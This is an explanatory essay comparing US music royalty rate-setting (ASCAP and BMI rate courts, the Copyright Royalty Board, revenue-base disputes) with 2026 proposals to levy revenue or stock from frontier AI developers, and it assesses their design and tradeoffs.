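# What Music Royalty Rate-Setting Teaches About Revenue Levies on Frontier AI Developers

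## How tribunals set music royalties

A revenue levy charges a company a percentage of its receipts. Lawmakers, researchers and AI executives have proposed such levies on the developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), some as taxes and some as binding promises to share a windfall. Whoever drafts one has to decide which receipts count, how to treat a chargeable product sold in a package with others, who checks the accounts, and what the company pays while it contests the bill. Few fields have as long a public record of disputes over a percentage of someone else's revenue as American music licensing. Federal judges have been able to set music fees since 1950, and specialised royalty tribunals have worked alongside them since 1978. Their decisions cover radio stations, streaming services, concert promoters, and cable companies, which pay for the television programmes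 they retransmit.

### Two copyrights in one recording

A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the musical work and one in the sound recording, and different people often own them. In *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States*, Ruwe (2025), a sitting royalty judge, defines the musical work as the composition with any lyrics and the sound recording as one particular performance of it, fixed on a CD or in a digital file.

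The Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2016) uses Taylor Swift as its example because she can claim royalties as both a songwriter and a singer. As a songwriter, she can collect when somebody copies, distributes or performs her notes and lyrics. As a singer, she can collect when somebody copies or distributes the recording of her voice, but only some digital performances of that recording earn her money. Congress exempted ordinary over-the-air broadcasts from the recording right, so an FM station that plays one of her records owes money for the song but not for the recording. If the station streams the same programme online, it owes money for both. This difference has more to do with history than with logic. *Money for Something* (2018) recounts that Congress extended rights to recordings late, as tape cassettes and then digital files made copying easy, and that many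 of the resulting laws were compromises between the owners and users of music.

Businesses pay for the use of a song in two ways. A business that performs it in public, such as a radio station or a concert promoter, pays a performing rights organisation, which passes the money on to songwriters and their publishers. A business that reproduces the song owes a mechanical royalty, which digital services using the statutory licence pay to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). A streaming service such as Spotify both performs and reproduces songs, so it owes both payments.

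Money for the recording goes to record labels and performers. Internet and satellite radio services, which choose the songs for the listener, can pay it through SoundExchange, a non-profit collective. Services that let the listener pick each song have to bargain with the labels directly, and no tribunal sets that price.

### ASCAP, BMI and the rate courts

Two performing rights organisations, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) and Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), dominate the American market. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, cited a trial judge's estimate that ASCAP's catalogue accounts for 46.5 percent of the market and BMI's for 45.4 percent. Two smaller organisations, SESAC and Global Music Rights, share the rest.

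These collectives mostly sell blanket licences, which cover everything in the catalogue for one fee. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Support of the Joint Motion*, from 2000, describes the usual fee as a percentage of the user's revenue, though some users pay a fixed sum or an amount based on floor space or seating. The fee does not depend on how much of the catalogue the user plays. Under a percentage fee, a station that doubles its advertising income owes ASCAP twice as much, even if it plays no more ASCAP songs. Revenue is used as a proxy for the value of the music, so a disagreement about what counts as revenue is also a disagreement about price.

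The government stepped in because users could not realistically refuse ASCAP, whose catalogue accounted for roughly 98 percent of music performances in 1941. According to the Justice Department's complaint, ASCAP's members had agreed to license only through ASCAP, forced users to take the whole catalogue, and refused licences to users who objected to the fee. The department filed its civil suit on 26 February 1941, and by 4 March the two sides had a consent decree, a court-supervised antitrust settlement. BMI, then a young rival, came under its own decree the same year.

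Those first decrees restricted how the collectives could sell, but they gave users no way to have a judge set the price. Movie theatres won a private suit against ASCAP in 1948, and the negotiations that followed produced an amended decree in 1950. Under it, a federal judge sets the fee if the parties cannot agree. Lawyers call this the rate court, although it is the federal district court in Manhattan acting under the decree. BMI's present decree dates from 1966, but BMI and the U.S. Department of Justice did not agree to add the same mechanism until 1994.

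The ASCAP version now in force is the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Second Amended Final Judgment*, entered in 2001. It requires ASCAP to license its entire catalogue to any music user who asks in writing, unless that user has failed to pay fees it indisputably owes. ASCAP then names the fee it considers reasonable. If they haven't agreed after sixty days, the user can ask the judge to set a fee, and after ninety days ASCAP can ask too. In the meantime the user may perform every song in the catalogue without paying. Either side can apply for an interim fee, and the judge initially presumes that the last licence shows the right amount. At trial ASCAP has to prove that its fee is reasonable. If it fails, the judge sets a reasonable fee based on all the evidence, with considerable discretion. ASCAP must then offer a comparable fee to every similarly situated user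 who asks for a licence. BMI's users can also perform songs first and pay later, and BMI carries the same burden of proof.

All of this favours the payer, because the rules exist to restrain a dominant seller. In American tax law, by contrast, the taxpayer ordinarily has to show that an assessment is wrong. A levy on AI developers modelled on the rate court would therefore use a procedure built to protect the party that owes the money.

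The decrees also limit the revenue base, the receipts to which the percentage applies. ASCAP may not insist on a percentage of a broadcaster's income from programmes that contain no ASCAP music, although a judge who sets the fee can choose any appropriate basis. ASCAP must offer broadcasters a per-programme licence, and it can set that fee as a percentage of the revenue attributable to each programme that uses its songs. BMI's decree, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment*, likewise ties the per-programme fee to the programmes or time slots in which BMI's songs appear. The idea of charging for part of a company's business and dividing its income accordingly is therefore about as old as the system.

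Much of the bargaining happens between trade bodies. The Radio Music License Committee negotiates for commercial radio stations, and some stations outside it have agreed to accept whatever fees it reaches through settlement or litigation. BMI (2018) told the rate court that the committee's settlement with BMI for 2010 to 2016 charged each station 1.7 percent of its "revenue subject to fee". A later case between the two, begun in 2022, also ended in a settlement, which they submitted in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Final Order* (2025). In both cases the judge's role was to approve the settlement, and the rate court gave either side an alternative if talks broke down.

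The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP, BMI, GMR, and SESAC have their say* counts six performing rights organisations in the United States, three of them founded since 2013. When the U.S. Copyright Office (2025) asked for comments on the increase in their number, broadcasters and venues complained that they now buy more licences to play the same songs, and that the newcomers are free of the restrictions on ASCAP and BMI. ASCAP replied that users had been paying too little and now pay true market value for some of those rights. Both accounts may be accurate. A rule that applies to named organisations lets songwriters and publishers move their catalogues to one it does not name, and a levy that listed today's AI developers could be avoided in a similar way.

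### The Copyright Royalty Board

For some uses of music, Congress has granted a statutory licence, so the user does not need a collective's permission. A public body sets the price.

This arrangement began with the player piano. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that piano rolls were not copies of the songs on them, so publishers had no claim. In 1909 Congress gave songwriters a right over mechanical reproduction, subject to a compulsory licence at two cents per use. No agency was responsible for adjusting the rate, which stayed at two cents until Congress raised it to 2.75 cents in 1976.

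Congress created the Copyright Royalty Tribunal at the same time to make later adjustments, with five commissioners appointed by the President. Critics thought the tribunal had too little to do. In 1993 Congress replaced it with panels of arbitrators convened for one case at a time. The panels drew different complaints because parties could not predict who would hear their case, the arbitrators built up little shared expertise, and participants in rate cases had to pay them $200 to $400 an hour. A 2004 statute replaced the panels with the present Copyright Royalty Board.

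The Board has three full-time judges, whom the Librarian of Congress appoints for staggered six-year terms. One must know copyright law well and another economics. They set rates independently, although the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, can correct their errors of law. Congress limited the Librarian's power to remove the judges, but in 2012 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) struck down those limits because it found that they conflicted with the Constitution's rules on appointments.

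Most of the Board's rate proceedings come round every five years. The statute, which appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Proceedings by Copyright Royalty Judges*, fixes the sequence in unusual detail:

1. The judges publish a notice. Anyone with a significant interest has thirty days to file a petition to participate, with a fee of $150.
2. The participants negotiate for three months.
3. Those who have not settled file written statements, with their witnesses' testimony and exhibits, four to five months later.
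4. Discovery follows for sixty days, during which each side can demand documents from the other. All the payers together may take ten depositions and put twenty-five written questions, and so may all the payees.
5. The participants hold another settlement conference, without the judges.
6. Whoever is left goes to a hearing, and the judges decide by majority vote. They have eleven months from the end of the settlement conference, and they must finish at least fifteen days before the old rates expire.

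Steps three and four come in an unusual order for litigation. A songwriters' group must put its case in writing before it can demand the streaming services' internal documents, though it can amend its filing for fifteen days after discovery closes.

A settlement can bind more people in these proceedings than it would in court. If some of the participants agree on a rate, the judges can adopt it for everyone who uses the licence, including services that never took part. They must first invite comments from those the rate would bind. They can decline to impose it on participants outside the deal if any participant objects and the judges find the terms unreasonable.

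A participant who has taken full part in a proceeding and is bound by its rates can appeal to the D.C. Circuit within thirty days of publication, but only against a formal determination. In *Music Choice v. Copyright Royalty Board*, Judge Millett (2026) held for that court that it could not review a ruling in which the Board had merely interpreted one of its own revenue definitions. If new rates arrive late, users keep paying the old ones and the parties settle the difference afterwards. For example, the Board announced its latest rates for digital performances of recordings on 13 March 2026, for a term that had begun on 1 January.

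Three of the Board's licences matter most for a comparison with levies.

Section 115 of the Copyright Act covers songs. Until 2018 a digital service had to license each composition separately, which was close to unworkable for a catalogue of millions. The Music Modernization Act replaced that system with a blanket licence and provided for a new collective, the MLC, to collect and distribute the royalties. The services pay the MLC's running costs through a separate assessment, so these costs don't reduce songwriters' royalties. The Copyright Office kept the MLC in its role in June 2026 after a first periodic review, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from June 2026* (2026). The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2025) opened the proceeding to set rates for 2028 to 2032 two years before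 they take effect.

Section 114 covers recordings played by digital services, such as internet or satellite radio, that don't let the listener choose each one. Section 112 covers the temporary server copies these services need to make. SoundExchange collects royalties under both. Companies that pipe background music into shops and restaurants pay only for the server copies, at a percentage of their "gross proceeds", because Congress exempted them from the performance right.

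Section 111 lets cable companies retransmit broadcast television, and Congress wrote the royalty percentages into the statute. The Board can change them only on narrow grounds. For example, it can adjust them for inflation to keep the royalty per subscriber at its real value of October 1976, but it must not change the rates if cable prices have risen faster than inflation. Cable companies pay the Copyright Office, which deposits the money in the Treasury. The Board decides how to divide it among film studios, sports leagues, broadcasters and other claimants.

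### A price and a levy

A royalty is the price of a right that the payer wants. A station buys a BMI licence because it wants to play the songs and could be sued for playing them without one. A levy on an AI developer is a tax or a promise to pay, and the developer receives nothing specific in return.

Statutory music licences and taxes also compel different parties. The licences mostly compel the seller. In the study behind the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and the Music Marketplace* (2015), publishers complained that section 115 kept them from controlling their works or holding out for higher royalties. The Copyright Office still disfavours new statutory licences except where a market cannot work. The user can turn the licence down, play something else, or buy rights directly from the songwriter. A taxpayer can avoid a tax only by leaving the business or the jurisdiction, while a promise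 binds only the companies that made it.

The difference between a royalty and a levy matters more for setting the rate than for measuring revenue. A judge in a music case can look for a benchmark, a price that comparable parties agreed for comparable rights. A legislature choosing a percentage for AI developers has no such price, because a levy isn't negotiated in a market. But both face the accounting problem of dividing revenue from a bundle. Deciding how much of a subscription counts as music revenue when the seller packages music with something else is almost the same problem as deciding how much revenue to assign to an AI model sold inside a suite of office software.

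The revenue base falls somewhere in between. Judges who set music royalties can ask whether a receipt has anything to do with the music, and in 2026 the Second Circuit objected to a definition that included concert income that did not reflect the music's value. The drafters of a levy can count any receipt they like, which spares them that argument but leaves them no obvious limit on what to include.

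Section 111 looks much like a tax on cable companies, since the law fixes the percentages they pay and the money passes through the Treasury. Chapter 10 of the Copyright Act is even closer to a tax. As Ruwe explains, anyone who imports, or makes and distributes, digital audio recorders or blank digital recording media in the United States owes a royalty on them, even if they never copy a song themselves. In return, the payment protects these companies from infringement suits over the devices and protects their customers' private copying. An AI levy would carry no such immunity unless its drafters added it.

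The table sets out the main payers and payees, with the receipts to which each percentage applies.

| Tribunal | Payer | Payee | Revenue base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate court (ASCAP and BMI decrees) | Radio stations | ASCAP or BMI, for songwriters and publishers | "Revenue subject to fee" in BMI's 2010–2016 licence |
| Rate court (BMI decree) | Concert promoters | BMI, for songwriters and publishers | Traditionally the face value of tickets |
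| Copyright Royalty Board, section 115 | Music streaming services | The MLC, for songwriters and publishers | The service's revenue from its music offering, alongside other measures |
| Copyright Royalty Board, section 114 | Satellite radio | SoundExchange, for labels and performers | Gross revenue from the radio service |
| Copyright Royalty Board, section 112 | Background-music services | SoundExchange, for labels and performers | "Gross proceeds" from the use of recordings |
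| Congress, with limited adjustment by the Copyright Royalty Board, section 111 | Cable companies | The Treasury, for owners of retransmitted programmes | Subscriber receipts for basic service that includes broadcast stations |

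## Proposals to levy the revenue of frontier AI developers

Every royalty in the table above has a payer, a payee and a revenue base. Proposals for AI levies have the same parts, although their sponsors have not always specified all of them, and Congress has passed none of the proposals. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, lists taxes on bases ranging from data-centre water to layoffs. Most of the 34 would not tax an AI developer's sales or profit. The rest would take a share of one or the other. One Senate bill uses sales only to decide which companies would have to hand over half their stock.

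### A promise about profits

The earliest detailed proposal relies on a contract rather than a tax. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests that AI firms commit in advance to donate a share of any extraordinary profits they later earn. The binding contract would compare a firm's profits before income tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using 1 percent of that total as a rough threshold for a windfall. Gross world product exceeds $100 trillion a year, so a company would need annual profits of more than $1 trillion to reach the threshold.

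A schedule called the windfall function sets how much a firm owes on its profits. Its percentages are marginal, like income tax rates, so each applies only to the profit within its bracket. A firm nearing the windfall threshold would already owe small amounts. The money would go to a distributor, the other party to the contract, which could spend it anywhere in the world, whereas taxes mostly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them. The distributor might not be able to make a reluctant signatory pay.

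American directors must act in the corporation's interests, and a promise to give away profits might seem to breach that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the promise has a low expected cost, because the firm will probably never earn enough to trigger it, and that it can improve relations with employees, customers and governments. But the low chance of a payout also limits what the clause can do. A developer could put a great many people out of work without ever earning 1 percent of world output, and a developer whose costs keep pace with its income would have no profits to share.

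### A percentage of model sales

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a charge that would apply from the first sale. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amodei said the federal government could take 3 percent of the revenue from model use and have it "redistributed in some way", and that he added this was against his own economic interest. He published a less detailed essay in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), he wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments may need to pay everyone a basic income, funded by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax. A higher capital gains tax would fall on investors in every industry, so it would hardly be a levy on AI developers.

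In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg proposes that the leading AI companies add a surcharge of, for example, 10 percent to what they charge for tokens, the units of text or data in which they meter model use. Weinberg founded the search company DuckDuckGo, which buys AI services, and he has offered to pay a levy as a customer. Congress would hold the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to spend it. The 10 percent roughly matches what employers pay in payroll taxes, so a company that replaced a worker with software would not escape that cost. Although Weinberg calls this a token tax, it is a percentage of the price, so the tax on the same tokens would halve if their price halved.

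The investor Mark Cuban has also called for a token tax. The AI Daily Brief, a podcast newsletter, warned that a fixed sum per token would become punishing as token prices fell.

*AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reported in March that Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting what his office called a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. "Progressive" presumably means that companies with more revenue would pay a higher percentage. "Non-deductible" means that companies could not subtract the tax from their taxable profit, so it would cost them more than a deductible expense of the same size. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed legislation for an "AI Horizon Fund", which Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes as an attempt to tap tech profits to address job losses. The Tax Foundation article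 *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel* (Muresianu) notes that an earlier outline of the fund left open whether the industry would pay on profits or on revenue.

### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

The most complete revenue proposal is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in Congress on 6 August 2026. The bill would create an excise tax, a tax on a particular product or activity rather than on income.

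*AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, gives the bill's main terms. The tax would apply to certain firms that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products). Each firm would calculate its tax in two ways every year and pay the larger amount. One calculation takes 2 percent of the market value of the tokens the firm processes. The other takes 3 percent of what it receives for AI services, plus the value of certain dealings with related companies. Music lawyers would recognise this as a greater-of formula. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses.

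Two accounts of the token calculation differ. PRIA describes a tax on tokens "processed", while the sponsors' press release, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), describes a tax on the tokens that companies "sell". Under PRIA's wording, a developer with a popular free chatbot could owe tax on vast numbers of tokens that brought in no money.

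Casar included two calculations because AI companies define their own tokens. Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, note that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and that a company can change how it counts over time. In an interview that appears in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher figure prevents companies from gaming the tax by redefining the token. That risk seems smaller than he suggests if PRIA is right that the bill taxes the tokens' market value, because a company that redefined its tokens to halve the count would presumably double the price of each one.

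The rates depend on U-4, a government measure that counts the unemployed and people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5 percent, and both rise when it goes higher. They rise whether or not AI caused the unemployment, so an ordinary recession would raise the tax too, although the Treasury could suspend or adjust it in an extraordinary national emergency.

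Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the developer may never receive a payment to tax. The tax would instead fall on the company that deploys the model, but only if it does so to reduce workforce costs, which will be hard to establish. Wamhoff and colleagues, discussing taxes on automation in general, give the example of a law firm that adopts AI tools and hires fewer new associates without laying anyone off. A tax office would have to work out how many associates the firm would otherwise have hired.

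All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would award grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofit organisations to create jobs in fields such as child care and housing. The House has sent the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee but has not voted on it. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

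### Data-centre receipts

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the data centres in which the models run. *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), an August white paper by the committee's Democratic staff, outlines a gross receipts tax on data-centre operators in the United States. Such a tax applies to everything a business takes in, before it subtracts any costs. The rate would be a "low single-digit" percentage, but the staff have not chosen a number.

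The operator is usually the company that runs the centre and can sell its services, even if another company owns the building. A developer that rents computing would therefore not owe the tax directly, although the operator would have a strong incentive to charge it more. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments at companies that don't sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators, unless they sell to one of the giant cloud companies. For all but the largest operators, equipment that predates 2024 would reduce the bill in proportion to its share of the centre's assets. A centre with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less.

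A company that runs its own AI service in its own data centre makes no sale, so there are no receipts to tax. To close this gap, the staff propose a deemed minimum, calculated from the centre's costs (part of the cost of its buildings and equipment, plus rent, wages and electricity) with a profit margin added. Each year the operator would pay on its actual receipts or on the minimum, whichever is higher. The minimum would apply to the biggest operators, for example those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. It would also apply to any centre that does more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-centre services. That customer might well be a large AI developer, and its size would then affect the tax another company owes.

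Wyden wants the money to go first to people whom AI harms economically, but the white paper invited comments on how to spend it. The staff planned to publish draft legislation in autumn 2026. They had not settled how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, but the tax would apply to services sold to American customers from data centres in orbit.

### Half the company, paid in stock

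Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposes that the government take stock in AI companies instead of money. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require an AI company to issue enough new shares for the Treasury to hold half of its stock. A company with 100 million shares outstanding would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company later issued more stock, to raise money or to pay employees, it would have to give the government a matching amount.

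The Sanders bill is a revenue levy only in a loose sense, because it uses revenue only to determine which companies pay. The tax applies to a company whose gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million a year, and the percentage is the same at $201 million as at $20 billion. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips and other hardware for them, advanced robotics, and the sale of any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is much broader than Osmonbekov's description of its targets as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Some companies would first have to split off their AI business, and the tax would then fall only on the separated company.

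The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners, who would vote the shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, on direct payments to Americans or on needs such as health care and housing. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start at about $7 trillion and pay around $1,000 a person in its first year. The payments would fall if AI share prices did. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its half. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), objected that the bill would also create an entirely new regulatory regime for the technology industry.

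Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee that day. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy shows no action since then (*S 4825*, 2026). The bill also lapses in January.

The bill's findings quote OpenAI in support. In *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, the company proposed a public wealth fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". That phrase does not specify what OpenAI would contribute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sanders in June and agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies. OpenAI did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether it supports the proposed taxes or public-ownership schemes.

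### The case for and against taxing revenue

Supporters of a revenue charge point out that the leading developers have no profits to tax. Ramzanali, who has publicly backed Casar's jobs programme, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI lose money and so pay no federal corporate income tax. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, which would shrink if software replaced workers, while the software's makers might still be reporting losses. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* cites a worst-case estimate from the Windfall Trust that developed countries could lose 15 percent of their tax revenue this way. Profits are also easier to move than sales. Wamhoff and colleagues complain that technology companies have long used accounting to shift profits on paper to countries that barely tax them.

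The drawback of a revenue levy is that it doesn't depend on costs. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in sales and $11 billion in costs. It owes no corporate income tax, but a 3 percent levy on sales would add $300 million to its loss. If its costs fell to $9 billion, the levy would take 30 percent of its profit, compared with the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. If its costs were $5 billion, the levy would take 6 percent. A revenue levy therefore takes the largest share of profit from companies with thin margins, which are often newer.

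Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, who write for the Tax Policy Center and the Brookings Institution, doubt that developers would bear the cost of a token tax. They argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the cost can spread across the economy because businesses use AI to produce other things. They also see a conflict between the tax's aims. A tax heavy enough to slow the spread of AI would shrink its own base and forgo some of the growth AI would bring, while one that raised substantial revenue would probably do little to slow AI. Muresianu thinks slowing AI would be a mistake in any case, and compares the idea to a tax on railways in the late nineteenth century.

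At the rates in the current proposals, the effect on adoption looks small. The AI Daily Brief puts the fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year. If that is right, a 3 percent surcharge would delay price cuts by about two days, and even if prices fell only tenfold a year, the delay would be less than five days. The objection is stronger against H.R. 10044 in a severe downturn, when its rates would have risen. It is also stronger where customers can switch providers, and the newsletter predicts that American businesses will send more of their work abroad if Washington taxes domestic providers. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes a similar warning from the Tax Foundation that Wyden's plans could push investment in data centres overseas.

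Low rates raise little money. A 3 percent charge would need more than $11 trillion of taxable sales, over a third of the American economy, to match the roughly $350 billion a year that the Sanders fund would pay out on the $7 trillion estimate. Gordon and Patel compare AI taxes with the national debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reach 175 percent of GDP by 2056. In the most favourable AI scenario they cite, faster growth holds the debt to about 126 percent, and they find that a narrow AI tax would not meaningfully change the debt outlook. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively, since most of the gains from AI are likely to go there. This is a good argument against using an AI levy to reduce the debt, but Casar wants one to pay for jobs, which costs far less.

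Wamhoff and colleagues argue that the tax code already favours machines, because a business can deduct the whole price of a $500,000 machine in the year it buys it, but deducts the same amount in wages over the ten years it pays them. Muresianu replies that wages have always been fully deductible, while investment often has not been. Neither point has much to do with a company that rents AI by the token, since it deducts that cost as it pays it, much as it does wages. The remaining difference is the payroll tax, which employers owe on wages but not on software. Weinberg's 10 percent would close that gap, and the case for doing so is narrower and more convincing than the claim about machines.

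In *The future of tax policy*, an article based on a working paper with Lee Lockwood, Korinek takes a position between the two camps. Korinek, who sits unpaid on Anthropic's economic advisory council, argues that a sensible AI tax must distinguish final services from productive investment. A chatbot subscription for private use would count as a final service, but a factory's use of the same model to run its machines presumably would not. None of the revenue proposals makes quite this distinction. Without it, the same activity could be taxed more than once. If Congress passed both Wyden's tax and Casar's, a data centre would be taxed on the rent it receives from a developer, and the developer would be taxed on the sales that pay the rent.

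In the interview on TaxProf Blog, Casar responded to economists who prefer a higher corporate tax. He said that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI itself would raise more money as AI use and unemployment grew. Revenue from the tax would be tied to unemployment only if AI were the cause. His point about profits is stronger, particularly for a company like Microsoft, where a higher corporate tax would fall on the profits from everything it sells. But a charge on AI revenue alone would require someone to decide how much of Microsoft's revenue comes from AI, which a tax on its total profit does not.

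| Proposal | Payer | Base | Rate | Trigger and exemptions | Recipient | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI firms that sign | Profit before income tax | Marginal brackets tied to gross world product | Nothing due until profits approach 1 percent of gross world product | A distributor, for the common good | Research proposal |
| Amodei's suggestion | AI companies | Revenue from model use | 3 percent | None named | Government, to redistribute | Public suggestion |
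| Weinberg's surcharge | Customers, through AI companies | Token charges | 10 percent, as an example | Would start at once | Protected fund for displaced workers | Public suggestion |
| Schatz draft | AI companies | Revenue | Progressive; no figure public | None named | State and local hiring of displaced workers | Draft, reported in March 2026 |
| H.R. 10044 (Casar) | Firms that develop, modify or sell access to large models; some deployers of open-weight models | Token value or AI service revenue, whichever gives more tax | 2 or 3 percent, rising with unemployment | Some research and nonprofit uses exempt | Work Protection Administration | In House committees |
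| Wyden white paper | Data-centre operators | Gross receipts or a cost-based minimum, whichever is higher | Low single digits | In-house IT, small local operators and, for most operators, pre-2024 equipment exempt | Undecided; displaced workers a priority | White paper; draft bill promised |
| S. 4825 (Sanders) | AI companies, including makers of chips and robots | Company stock | 50 percent, in new shares | More than $200 million a year in AI gross receipts | Sovereign wealth fund | In Senate committee |

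## Which receipts count as revenue

Casar's bill and Amodei's suggestion would both leave a tax office to decide whether many receipts count as revenue, such as income from advertisements beside a chatbot's answers or from sales that a cloud company makes on a developer's behalf. Music companies have litigated similar questions for years under much more detailed definitions of revenue.

### Revenue instead of profit

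Music royalties usually start from what the user takes in, before costs. One good reason is that songwriters don't control those costs. Suppose a radio station takes in $10 million a year and spends $9.5 million. If the owner raises her own salary by $400,000, the station's profit falls from $500,000 to $100,000. A royalty on profit would fall by four-fifths, although the station played the same songs to the same listeners, while a royalty on revenue would stay the same.

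Courts have also refused to subtract the cost of delivering music. In 2003 the Second Circuit decided a case between BMI and Music Choice, which supplies music channels to cable and satellite television subscribers. The trial judge had measured the music's value by the wholesale price that cable companies paid Music Choice, because subscribers' bills also covered cables and satellites. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that subscribers pay the retail price because they want the music and have no interest in financing a cable network.

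A licensee's profit can still influence the royalty percentage. When the Copyright Royalty Board set its first satellite radio rates, the statute required the judges to seek a fair return for copyright owners and a fair income for the companies using their recordings. The judges could lower the percentage for a licensee that was losing money without changing which receipts counted as revenue.

Even with revenue as the base, the drafter must decide which deductions to allow. Under the satellite radio rule, which FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, the company can leave out sales taxes, bad debts, some card and cancellation fees, and the commissions it pays for selling advertisements. Each deduction moves the base a little closer to profit. Deductions can also invite abuse. For example, a company could set up its own advertising agency and pay it a generous commission. An older rule for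 some subscription music services, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), capped the deduction for commissions at 15 percent and allowed it only for an agency that the service did not own or control.

Under the same older rule, if an advertiser paid in goods or services, the music service had to count their market value or its own published rate, whichever was lower. A service that gave a hotel chain airtime listed at $40,000 in return for rooms worth $50,000 would have counted $40,000.

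Money can also go to a related company. The satellite rule counts receipts that the licensee is entitled to but that go to a parent, wholly owned subsidiary or division, so a company could apparently keep money out of the royalty base by sending it to a subsidiary it owned 90 percent of. *Calculation of gross revenues for PSS*, the rule for certain older subscription services, extends to any subsidiary or affiliate. A larger weakness of both rules is that they count only money to which the licensee is entitled. If the customer's contract is with a sister company, the licensee may not be entitled to any of the money.

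### BMI and the price of a concert

From 1998 the North American Concert Promoters Association (NACPA) held a BMI blanket licence with fees based on the face value of tickets. Members paid 0.3 percent of face value for concerts in venues with fewer than 10,000 seats and 0.15 percent in larger ones. This came to 0.21 percent overall, before a 10 percent discount for administration. The fee base excluded taxes, parking, venue fees and ticket-service fees.

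Until the mid-1990s most promoters were small and local. Live Nation, AEG and their affiliates now pay about 90 percent of the fees under NACPA's licence, and the two companies also own the ticket sellers Ticketmaster and AXS. Service fees typically add about 20 percent to the face value, so a fan might pay $120 for a $100 ticket. The extra $20 goes to a sister company of the promoter and does not enter the royalty base.

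BMI ended the licence at the end of 2013 and, after years of failed negotiations, petitioned the rate court in September 2018. BroadwayWorld's *BMI Files Rate Court Action Against North America Concert Promoters Association* (2018) reported BMI's complaint that the rate vastly undervalued its writers' music. For concerts from July 2018 to the end of 2022, BMI wanted 0.8 percent of a wider base that would add the full price of tickets that went straight to the resale market, service fees that the promoter received, income from box suites and VIP packages, and sponsorship.

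After a five-week trial, Judge Louis Stanton decided the case in March 2023. He excluded sponsorship from the revenue base because it did not reflect the music, accepted the other additions, and set the rate at 0.5 percent. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court overturns BMI rate hike on concert promoters* (2026) calls this a 138 percent increase, but that understates the increase in fees because the base grew too. For a concert with $1 million of tickets at face value and $200,000 in service fees received by the promoter, the old formula gave BMI $2,100 and Stanton's gave it $6,000, nearly three times as much.

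The Second Circuit vacated both the base and the rate on 24 February 2026. Judge Steven Menashi's opinion relies heavily on terms the industry had already agreed to. The dozen American licences Stanton had compared all charged on face value, including some from collectives that no consent decree binds. Menashi held that a judge needs a compelling reason to impose a term with no precedent among the comparable deals.

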